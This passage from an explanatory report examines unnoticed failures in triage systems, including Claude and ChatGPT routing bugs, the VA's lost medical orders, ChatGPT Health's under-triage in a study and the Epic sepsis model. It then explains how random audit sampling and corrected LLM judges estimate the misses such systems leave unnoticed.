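Users noticed first. Some began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. When the reports continued, the company opened an investigation in late August. By then two more bugs had appeared. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, and the other sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy controls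 also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported.

Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The fix reached all of the company's own platform by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September. Anthropic also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would build tools for investigating user complaints without weakening privacy. All the figures come from Anthropic.

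### ChatGPT's broken switcher

On 7 August 2025, while GPT-5 was still reaching users, the router that chose between its fast and reasoning models stopped working. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been down "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, some queries were not reaching the reasoning model. Altman did not give the share of queries affected or the exact times.

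Users noticed the difference and posted examples of simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. Altman did not say whether OpenAI's own monitoring had caught the fault before the complaints began.

The outage was an infrastructure fault. But in the same post, Altman also announced changes to the switcher's "decision boundary", which determines whether a question goes to the fast model or the reasoning model, so that people would get the right model more often. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the bad answers came from the outage and how many from the decision boundary. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he suspected that the router might also send parts of one query to different models and produce contradictions when it joined their answers, but he could not confirm this.

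OpenAI doubled the usage limits for Plus subscribers and let them return to the older GPT-4o. It also promised to make it easier to request reasoning manually and to show more clearly which model was answering. Showing the model is the change most relevant to silent failure, because a user who can see that the fast model answered a hard question has a reason to ask again.

Later changes to the router had more to do with cost and users' habits than with faults. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short secondary summary, reports that the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but that fewer people used ChatGPT each day because they preferred fast replies to better ones. When OpenAI removed automatic switching from the free and Go plans that December, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back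 on Costs* described the change as a bet that people wouldn't notice.

If the usage figures are right, few free users chose reasoning themselves before the router existed, and most of the questions it used to escalate probably now stay on the fast model. How many of those are misses depends on how good the fast model has become, and OpenAI had improved it in the meantime. In February 2026, The Decoder (2026) still described a router that used the fast model when it classified a question as not needing reasoning. ChatGPT also used the fast model, however hard the question, when someone had run out of credits for the larger ones, which happened especially often on the free plan.

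### Medical orders in the "unknown queue"

The case with the best-documented harm involved no AI. On 24 October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began using a new electronic health record from Cerner (now Oracle Cerner) at its medical centre in Spokane, Washington. To order a scan, a test or an appointment, a clinician had to choose a location from a list, which included locations that the software had not matched to that type of order. If the clinician chose one of these, the software accepted the order and stored it in the "unknown queue", and the department that should have acted on it received nothing.

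*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the US Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, counts more than 11,000 undelivered orders between October 2020 and June 2021, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. The software sent orders it could not deliver to a default queue, as its designers intended, but staff at the medical centre did not know the queue existed.

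Clinicians had only the order screen to go by, and it showed that each order had gone through. The VA's previous software would not have let them sign an invalid order. In a statement to Congress later in July 2022, VA OIG (2022) used the word "insidiously" to describe how clinicians were left unaware of where their orders had gone. A VA briefing compared the system to a post office that hides undeliverable letters behind a bush instead of returning them to the sender.

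Staff found the first sign of trouble after only four days. Patients had asked about scans that nobody had scheduled, so a radiology technician reported lost orders to Cerner. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. Staff had created these orders while copying orders from the old system.

The problem was detected early, but repairs were slow. A Cerner employee had to send the medical centre a daily list of stranded orders, and staff then cancelled and re-entered each one. Cerner finished removing the unmatched locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022, more than 15 months after the system went live. The VA's health staff could not produce the list themselves until March 2022. On 23 June 2022, the head of the VA's records programme told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders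 on average. The inspectors had found 522 orders in the queue that morning, across six medical centres.

VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the stranded orders and identified 149 cases of harm: two major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The order went to the unknown queue and nobody made the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line and was hospitalized. In one of the minor cases, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment. The reviews took the clinicians more than 450 hours.

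The VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report. He blamed most unfulfilled orders on human error, such as data-entry mistakes, and argued that the radiology orders did not belong in the count. VA OIG rejected both points because the software had offered clinicians the invalid choices and because radiology staff had to deal with every stranded order. The inspectors did not independently check the VA's figures on harm.

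### Gmail's failed spam checks

Gmail's spam filter is a triage system for email, and on 24 January 2026 many of its checks failed to run. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) gives the duration as 4 hours and 53 minutes. Google reported "high failure rates" in spam checking but gave no percentage. Judging by its effects, this was also a plumbing fault.

Gmail still delivered the messages, but added a banner saying it had not scanned them for spam. Some promotional and social messages also lost their usual labels. According to The Independent's *Google confirms Gmail filtering issue as users are flooded with warning emails* (2026), users complained that their inboxes were filling with advertising and warnings to be careful with messages. Google acknowledged the fault on its public status page while it was happening. The checks were working again within five hours, but some users then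 had delivery delays of up to ten minutes (Google, 2026).

This failure was visible because Gmail kept "not checked" separate from "checked and safe". The software in the security centre where a backup model returned blank verdicts did not make that distinction, so messages just stopped appearing in the chat room. The drawback of Gmail's approach is that putting a warning on many harmless messages teaches people to ignore it. That is probably acceptable for an outage of a few hours, but would be less so for a fault that lasted a month.

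### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

The two medical evaluations concern wrong judgements, whereas in the four cases so far software sent items to the wrong place. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, answers questions about symptoms and can recommend how soon to see a doctor. It acts as a triage model for people at home, and no nurse or doctor reviews its recommendation before the patient sees it.

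*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases. Three doctors had decided in advance how urgent each case was, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department at once. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down or exaggerated the symptoms.

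The result that made headlines was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department. That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses, which cover just two medical scenarios. One was an asthma attack. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. The researchers wrote each scenario with and without test results, and they also ran a separate set of four textbook emergencies:

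| Scenario | Test results included | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma attack | No | 16 | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Yes | 16 | 5 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | No | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | Both versions | 128 | 0 |

Adding the textbook emergencies to the total would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. In the table, ChatGPT Health recognised conditions well known to be urgent but had trouble when the urgency depended on how the illness was developing. In the asthma case, it correctly explained that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, but then reasoned that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

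It also overestimated urgency. Of the 128 responses to cases that patients could safely have monitored at home, 65% recommended a doctor's visit, though none recommended an emergency department. In borderline cases, a remark from a friend or relative raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The study found no significant effect of race, but it had too little data to rule one out. The under-triage rate for Black patients could have been anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

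ChatGPT Health has a second triage mechanism, a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. In one test case, a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the results had no bearing on the danger. The researchers could not see why. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts.

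Ramaswamy and colleagues report that every query returned a properly structured response, with no errors or refusals, so nothing in the output marked the dangerous answers. A model's stated confidence may not help either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbot had stated high confidence in all 23. Across the whole study, 95.6% of recorded confidence ratings were high, so the rating carried almost no information.

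### How much the test format matters

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) soon responded to the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, arguing that the test was too much like an exam. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters using only the information in the message, and it could not ask questions, whereas a person at home would write freely and could answer follow-up questions.

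They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region, so they gave the original cases to six other leading models. On the same two emergencies, they compared three formats:

| How the case was written | How the model had to answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | One of four letters | 17% |
| In a patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| In a patient's own style | One of four letters | 21% |

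Free text did worst, the opposite of what their criticism would suggest. But other language models had converted the free-text answers into letters, and every answer those models counted as under-triage had advised same-day care. The scale had no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now". Also, 60% of the free-text answers told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something the patient had to check or report, which a single-message test cannot score.

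An earlier experiment by the same team, using an asthma case it had prepared with the help of language models, had the opposite result. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it answered freely, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 25 to 0, while two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the measured miss rate depends on the format. They do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, and they acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored. A triage model in an automated pipeline normally has to return a label from a fixed list, much like the letters in the exam, so an operator who judges the model by its written explanations could get a very different miss rate from the one the pipeline will have.

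Other tools have done better, at least by their own measures. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no reports of serious harm due to the tools. The studies it covers define under-triage differently, and the lowest rate may reflect a definition that counted only harmful cases.

Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people with emergencies will use it anyway, and they call for independent safety testing before such tools are widely released. They collected the tool's responses from 9 to 11 January, starting two days after its launch, and published on 23 February. This kind of test cannot show how long real users received such advice or whether it harmed anyone, and the model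 may have changed since.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body reacts to an infection by damaging its own organs, and delayed treatment causes deaths. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, built a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Version 1 was a form of logistic regression and became one of the most widely used models of its kind.

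In 2021 an external validation examined how well the Epic sepsis model worked for patients already admitted to hospital. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study at two emergency departments in Houston, found that at the standard alert threshold, recall was 33% and 12% of the alerts were correct. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would miss 67 and produce about 240 false alarms. The errors were in the model's predictions, since the software delivered the alerts as designed.

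Hospital staff would have seen the model's false alarms but not the alerts it failed to send, so researchers had to establish separately which patients had sepsis. The patients it missed were still in hospital, where doctors and nurses could recognise the illness without the model. A missed alert was therefore less dangerous there than in a pipeline that closes the case.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs ranged across studies from 0.47, slightly worse than random scores, to 0.83. Some of this variation may come from how researchers count successes. Many studies evaluate each patient once, for example by the highest score during the whole stay. If that score came after a doctor had already started treatment, the study would count an unneeded warning as a success.

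Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a more flexible method and learns from local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff received many alerts, most of them false. The study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients, and notes that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

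### Detection times, and the cases nobody found

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Fault | Known extent | Who noticed | Time until noticed | Time until repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude servers, 2025 | Plumbing | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Users | Days, then about three weeks to an investigation | 30 days to the first fix, 44 to the last |
| ChatGPT switcher, 2025 | Plumbing, with a change to its judgement as well | Not published | Users | About a day at most | Part of a day |
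| VA unknown queue, 2020–22 | Plumbing, no AI | Over 11,000 orders | Patients, then a technician | 4 days | Over 15 months to a warning for clinicians, with orders still stranded after 20 |
| Gmail spam checks, 2026 | Plumbing | Not published | Users, who saw a banner | Hours | Under 5 hours |
| ChatGPT Health, 2026 | Judgement | 33 of 64 test responses | Researchers | Testing began 2 days after launch | Not known |
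| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Judgement | 67% of sepsis cases in one validation | Researchers | Not known | New version in November 2022 |

VA staff knew about lost orders within a week, yet orders were still getting lost more than a year and a half later. At Anthropic, the delay was in diagnosis, between the first complaints and when engineers could tell that the complaints had a common cause.

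In all four live cases, the people affected could see that something was wrong. Patients knew they were waiting for a scan, and ChatGPT users could recognise a mistake in simple arithmetic. Researchers found the two judgement faults by comparing the tools with known answers.

The table includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it can't show whether plumbing faults are more common than judgement faults. Suppose each causes 100 failures, and people notice 80 of the plumbing failures and 5 of the judgement failures. Plumbing would then account for 94% of the known cases while causing half of the failures. The table also leaves out failures that were noticed but never made public. Anthropic and OpenAI had many users complaining in public, and the VA has an inspector general who can demand documents, but a company that quietly fixes a misrouted queue has little reason to write about it.

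The detection times have the same bias. They come only from failures that have been detected, so they leave out any that have been running unnoticed for years, and their average would be too short.

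## Sampling the items that were set aside

An operator can estimate how many misses have gone unnoticed by drawing items at random from the set-aside pile and having a better judge decide each one again from scratch. These items form an audit sample. The bank's pile of 93,300 items a day contains only 200 misses, so a sample that seems large may contain none.

### Why the sample must come from the pile

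Specialists at the bank already label 6,700 escalated items a day. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on escalated items alone can't put any useful limit on the number of misses, however many labels there are. The proof compares the real set-aside pile with an imaginary one in which all 93,300 items are serious. The escalated items and their labels are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only those labels must give the same limit for both, and that limit has to allow for 93,300 misses to be right about the imaginary pile.

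Sampling from the whole day's intake would also work, but it wastes labels on items that specialists have already seen. The bank would need only about 7% more labels for the same limit on misses, because it sets aside most of its intake. A pipeline that set aside only a fifth of its items would need five times as many labels as it would if it sampled only those items.

### Drawing and judging the items

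The bank fixes the triage model, the threshold and the sample size before anyone looks at a label. Software then uses a random number generator to pick items from everything that was actually set aside, including items that got there by default or through a dead queue. Because the sample is based on the path each item took, not the score it received, it can reveal pipeline faults as well as the model's errors. Picking items that customers complained about would reintroduce verification bias.

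A fraud specialist reads each original message and decides whether it needed the strong path. The specialist should not see the score, the route or the small model's reply. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) makes independent judgements a condition for any meaningful estimate of recall. Language models used as judges need the same precaution. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a model audited the work of a chain of Claude agents and had to name the agent responsible for any defect. It named one in 62.6% of the faultless runs in which an agent had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of the runs that had a defect. An auditor that saw the label "routine" might repeat it just as readily.

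Even with the label hidden, a specialist who knows that every audited item comes from the pile might stop expecting a serious message after a few hundred routine ones. The bank can mix in some items that the triage model escalated. Adding 600 of them to 1,400 from the pile would raise the share of serious messages from 0.2% to about 8%.

Specialists make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark one in a thousand routine messages as serious, they will add about 93 false misses to the estimate for the pile. A second specialist can prevent most of this with little extra work, because only the few items marked as serious need another look. Serious items that a specialist overlooks are harder to deal with. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if the specialist recognises at least a known share of serious items, the upper limit on misses stays valid when divided by that share. A limit of 200 misses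 becomes 250 if the specialist might overlook up to one serious item in five.

### From misses found to recall

If the specialist finds k misses in a sample of n items, the estimated residual rate is k/n. Multiplying it by the size of the pile, N, gives the estimated number of misses. If F is the number of serious items among those escalated, then

estimated recall = F / (F + N × k/n).

Suppose the bank checks 2,000 items and finds four misses. The residual rate is 0.2%, the estimated number of misses is 187, and recall is 1,800/1,987, or 90.6%. That is close to the true 90%, but another sample could easily have given a different estimate.

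The familiar way to show this uncertainty, adding and subtracting about two standard errors, works badly for such small counts. If the sample contains no misses, it gives a range of zero width. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids this. Its 95% upper limit is the highest residual rate at which a sample of n items would still have a 5% chance of containing k misses or fewer. If k is zero, the limit is

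1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 500 shows only that the residual rate is probably below 0.6%, which for the bank still allows about 560 misses a day and recall of 76%.

The table gives results for a sample of 2,000 from one day's pile:

| Misses found | Estimated misses in the pile | Upper limit on misses | Estimated recall | Recall is at least |
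|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 140 | 100% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 93 | 290 | 95.1% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 187 | 430 | 90.6% | 80.8% |
| 6 | 280 | 550 | 86.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 373 | 670 | 82.8% | 72.8% |

If true recall were 90%, the bank would find two or fewer misses in about one audit in five, and six or more in about one in four. A drop in measured recall from 95% to 86% between two such audits could therefore be due to chance alone. With four misses, the two-sided 95% interval for recall runs from 79% to 97%.

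Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a filter sets aside 70,000 of 100,000 sentences and an auditor checks 300 of them. If none of the 300 is relevant, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that the filter set aside at most 853 relevant sentences. If one is relevant, that limit rises to 1,287.

### How many items to check

The right sample size depends on the question. If the bank only wants an example of a miss, 500 items may be too few, because there is a 34% chance that none of them is a miss ((1 − 200/93,300)^500 ≈ 0.34). About 1,400 items give a 95% chance of at least one miss, and about 2,150 give a 99% chance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes the same calculation for audits that check whether researchers still understand work done by AI. It assumes that a quarter of audits would reveal a failure, so 17 audits are enough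 for a 99% chance of finding one. The bank needs more than a hundred times as many items because its misses are more than a hundred times rarer.

Proving high recall takes more than this. A sample of 1,400 with no misses would show that recall is at least 90%, but a model with recall of exactly 90% would produce such a sample only one time in 20. A model needs recall well above the level being tested to pass regularly. Showing recall of 99% would take about 13,600 items from one day's pile with no misses.

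A cleverer procedure can't reduce these numbers by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider audits that may choose each item after seeing the previous labels and may stop at any time. Such an audit should wrongly rule out m or more misses with a probability of at most δ, wherever in the pile they are. If there are no misses at all, it should fail to rule them out with a probability of at most β. On a pile without misses, it must then check on average at least

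(1 − β − δ) × N / m

items. For the bank, with m at 200 and both error rates at 5%, the minimum is 420. The simple random sample needs 1,387, so no other design could do the same job with less than about a third of the work.

Detecting a change is harder still. Suppose the bank knows from long experience that its residual rate is 0.21% and wants to notice if it doubles. If it aims for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the change, the usual approximation gives a sample of roughly 3,800 items. The bank would expect eight misses in that sample at the old rate and 16 at the new one. Because misses come in whole numbers, no alarm threshold meets both targets with that sample. An alarm at 13 misses would be false about 7% of the time, and an alarm at 14 would catch only about 75% of doublings. Meeting both targets takes about 4,200 items and an alarm at 15.

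If the old rate is an estimate from an earlier sample, the bank needs about 8,600 items in each of the two samples. If the bank checks 200 items a day, collecting a sample of 3,800 items takes 19 days, and a doubled miss rate produces 3,800 extra misses in that time.

### Elusion tests in litigation

Lawyers have used this kind of sample for years. In a large lawsuit, software may sort millions of documents into those that lawyers will review or hand over and those that nobody will read. An elusion test is a random sample of the unread documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari refer readers to *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013) for the reasoning behind the test. Grossman and Cormack wrote the glossary to give the field a common vocabulary.

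According to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, elusion tests are joining or replacing the older control set method. A control set is a random sample of the whole collection that lawyers label and keep out of the software's training data. When few documents are relevant, the sample contains too few relevant ones to measure recall well. With an elusion test, lawyers can use nearly everything they have reviewed to train the software.

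The usual way of choosing the sample size can be very misleading. Lawyers often ask for "95% confidence with a 5% margin of error", which takes about 385 documents whatever the size of the collection. The margin applies to the residual rate, not to recall. On the bank's pile, five percentage points are 4,665 items, enough to reduce recall to 28%. Even if all 385 sampled items were routine, the exact limit would allow about 720 misses, and so recall of 71%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how precisely sampling can measure recall, and says that quoting margins of error adds to the confusion. Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) had already warned that small samples which find nothing create a false impression of perfect recall.

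ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* adds that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. Suppose the bank's specialists wrongly dismiss 100 of the 1,800 serious items that reach them. The formula would use the 1,700 they recognised and give recall of 1,700/1,900, or 89.5%, although the process as a whole caught 1,700 of 2,000, or 85%. The escalated items that the bank mixed into the audit to keep its judges alert can also reveal these errors.

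A second sample, drawn from the items the filter selected, is essential if the strong path is a larger model whose decisions nobody checks. In the example with 100,000 sentences, an auditor also checks 500 of the 30,000 selected sentences and finds 100 relevant. This puts the number of relevant sentences the filter caught at 4,983 or more. With at most 853 misses, recall is at least 85%, with 95% confidence that both limits hold.

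### Checking risky items more often

If the bank samples every item with the same probability, most of the messages it labels will be plainly routine. It could instead check more of the items that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the riskiest tenth of the pile, 9,330 items, holds 140 of the 200 misses. If the bank checks 1,000 items from this tenth and 1,000 from the rest, it will find about 16 misses, compared with about four if it draws all 2,000 with equal probability.

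It can't simply divide 16 by 2,000, because that would imply about 750 misses in the pile. Each miss has to count for the number of items it represents. If item i had a probability π_i of entering the sample, the estimated total is

the sum of 1/π_i over all the misses found.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. A miss from the risky tenth counts as 9.3 misses, because the bank checked one item in 9.3. A miss from the rest counts as 84. The estimate is correct on average, provided that every item had some chance of selection and the software recorded that chance. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) used a sample with known selection probabilities to compare document-review methods, although people had judged only part of the collection, and imperfectly.

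The gain in precision is smaller than the number of misses found would suggest:

| How the bank divides 2,000 labels | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| At random over the whole pile | 4 | 96 |
| 1,000 in the risky tenth, 1,000 in the rest | 16 | 80 |
| 670 in the risky tenth, 1,330 in the rest | 11 | 76 |
| All 2,000 in the risky tenth | 30 | No estimate for the rest |

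Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the confident errors, the 60 misses scattered among 83,970 items that the model considered safe. If the sample is split equally between the risky tenth and the rest, these errors contribute about 80% of the variance. Suppose the bank finds 15 misses in the risky tenth. If it finds none in the rest, which happens about half the time, it will estimate 140 misses in total. If it finds one, the estimate rises to 224, and if it finds two, to 308.

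The method in the last row finds the most misses and might be best if the bank only wanted training examples, but it would never reveal a new kind of fraud that the model scored as safe. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* gives auditors wide freedom to pick what seems important or risky, but advises them to choose some cases at random to track trends.

The US Internal Revenue Service does something similar with tax audits. It chooses most of the returns it audits because they look suspicious, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample. The program samples some groups of taxpayers at higher rates than others and weights the results to correct for this. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formulas that pick suspicious returns. Ordinary audits could not do either job well, because they reveal little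 about the returns that the formulas score as low-risk.

### When a model does the judging

A large language model can judge far more items than a specialist can, but its mistakes matter more when misses are rare. Suppose a model judge examines the bank's whole pile, recognises 90% of the misses and raises a false alarm on 1% of routine items. It will flag 180 real misses and about 930 routine items. An operator who counted every flagged item as a miss would report about 1,110 misses and recall of 62%.

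The judge's errors may also follow a pattern. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes biases towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and answers from the judge's own model family. If the judge and the bank's small model come from the same family, the judge may accept the small model's replies too readily. This is another reason to hide those replies and to have a person check some of the judge's decisions.

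Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare ways to correct a model judge with a small, randomly chosen set of human labels. The oldest, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. If p is the share of items the judge flags, q₁ the share of real misses it recognises and q₀ the share of routine items it correctly passes, then

residual rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

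With the bank's true figures, the formula gives exactly 0.21%. But the bank has to estimate q₀, and a small error in that estimate changes the result a lot. If the false-alarm rate estimated from human labels were 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give 304 misses, and at 1.2% it would give a negative number. Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 human labels.

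Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average error directly. The operator has people label m random items that the judge has also labelled, and calculates

residual rate = p − (share flagged by the judge in the human-labelled set − share that people found to be misses there).

If the judge flags 24 of 2,000 human-labelled items but people find only four misses, the judge's rate is one percentage point too high. The operator therefore subtracts one point from the judge's rate for the whole pile. The corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples it varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

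A refinement, PPI++, also decides how much weight to give the judge, from none to full. Putting the bank's figures into the variance formulas gives these standard errors for the estimated number of misses, with 2,000 human labels and a judge that recognises 90% of misses:

| Method | Judge with 1% false alarms | Judge with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 96 | 96 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 238 | 82 |
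| PPI | 212 | 74 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 89 | 63 |

With the 1% judge, two of the corrections are worse than ignoring the judge, because random variation in its false alarms obscures the few real misses. PPI++ gives this judge a weight of only about 0.16 and gains about as much as 330 extra human labels would. A judge with a tenth as many false alarms is much more useful. Before paying for a judge, the operator should test its false-alarm rate on routine items, since a rate that sounds low may still be several times the residual rate.

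These methods also need enough human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites research by Eyre and Madras, who found that PPI can do worse than classical statistics when there are very few labels. The paper's software requires at least 15 labels. That minimum may suit a comparison of two chatbots, but a random sample of 15 items from the bank's pile would have only about a 3% chance of including a miss.

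The bank can get more from the same judge by choosing which items people label. Specialists could check all 1,110 flagged items and use the remaining 890 labels on a random sample of the unflagged ones. They would find the 180 misses that the judge recognised, and the standard error would fall to about 46, but the guaranteed limit would not improve. Even if all 890 sampled unflagged items were routine, the other unflagged items could still include up to about 310 misses that both models got wrong. The total could then be as high as 490, compared with 430 when a plain random sample of 2,000 contains four misses.

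### Looking more than once

The limits above are valid for one planned look at the data. A bank that tests for a higher miss rate every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The bank can require stronger evidence each week, or use a sequential method whose error rate stays within its limit however often the bank tests.

People can also keep drawing samples until they get the result they want. A sample of 500 has a 34% chance of containing no misses at the bank's true miss rate. A team that discards any sample containing a miss and draws another has an 88% chance of getting a clean one within five attempts. The bank can prevent this by recording every sample before anyone judges it.

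Another mistake is to repair the model and test it again on the same items. Suppose engineers find four misses in a sample of 2,000, adjust the triage model until it escalates all four, and run the sample again. Finding no misses this time doesn't show that at most 140 remain in the pile, because the model may have learned to escalate only those four messages. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that once the results of an audit have influenced the model, certifying it requires fresh labels. The old labels are still useful for training.

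The same rule applies to choosing a threshold. If the bank compares ten thresholds and picks the best, it has ten chances of being misled. Showing that the residual rate is below 0.5% takes 598 clean items for one threshold, but 1,058 for each of ten. The bank can avoid the extra work if it fixes the target and the list of thresholds in advance. It starts with the lowest threshold, which escalates the most, and moves up the list until one fails the test. It then uses the last threshold that passed. Raising the threshold can only add misses, so the bank chooses wrongly only if the first threshold that is too high passes by mistake. Each test can therefore keep the full 5% error rate.

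### What an audit costs

When the strong path is a person, an audit takes little staff time compared with what triage saves. At five minutes an item, the bank's specialist team would need about 970 more people to handle everything set aside, but only two to check 200 of those items a day.

The comparison is less favourable if the strong path is a larger model. Suppose a call to a frontier model costs two cents and routing cuts the bill by 74%, as in LangChain's test. Routing then saves $1,480 a day on 100,000 requests. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, checking 200 items costs about $670, or 45% of the saving. If the frontier model cost a fifth of a cent per call, the audit would cost more than four times what routing saves. The operator could then check fewer items, use a model judge with human corrections, or ask whether routing is worth it.

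Small pipelines have a similar difficulty, because the required sample size depends mainly on the residual rate and hardly at all on how many items were set aside. An office that handles 1,000 items a day with the same error rates would need to label about 1,400 items, everything it sets aside in a day and a half, to have a good chance of seeing one miss. It could spread the labeling over several months, but would then learn about a fault months late.

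An operator who has estimated the cost of a miss can also work out how much auditing is worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that a miss costs 50 times as much as a needless escalation, and that checking one item costs the same as a needless escalation, which we take as the unit of cost. A doubled miss rate then costs an extra 10,000 units a day, so checking 3,800 items is worthwhile if it reveals the problem half a day earlier. If such a doubling happens once a year, checking *a* items per day costs 365 × *a* per year, and the delay until detection costs about 10,000 × 3,800/*a*. The total is lowest at about 320 items per day, which would reveal the doubling in about 12 days. If the doubling happens once in ten years, the total is lowest at about 100 items per day. These figures are rough guides, since nobody knows in advance how often a model will deteriorate or by how much.

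### Second readings of cervical smears

United States law requires laboratories that screen for cervical cancer to recheck some of their negative results. A technician looks at cells from a patient's cervix under a microscope and decides whether any seem abnormal. According to PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, the laboratory must have at least 10% of the slides judged negative read again before it releases the reports. The sample must include some slides chosen at random and some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The technicians should not know which slides will be chosen, and only staff with specified qualifications can do the second reading.

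A second reading of a tenth of the negatives can correct at most about a tenth of the misses, unless the high-risk patients selected for it include an unusually large share of them. If the bank rechecked a random tenth, it would check 9,330 items a day and find 20 misses. Recall would rise from 90% to 91% while the specialist team more than doubled, so random checking is an inefficient way to reduce the miss rate, though it is a good way to measure it.

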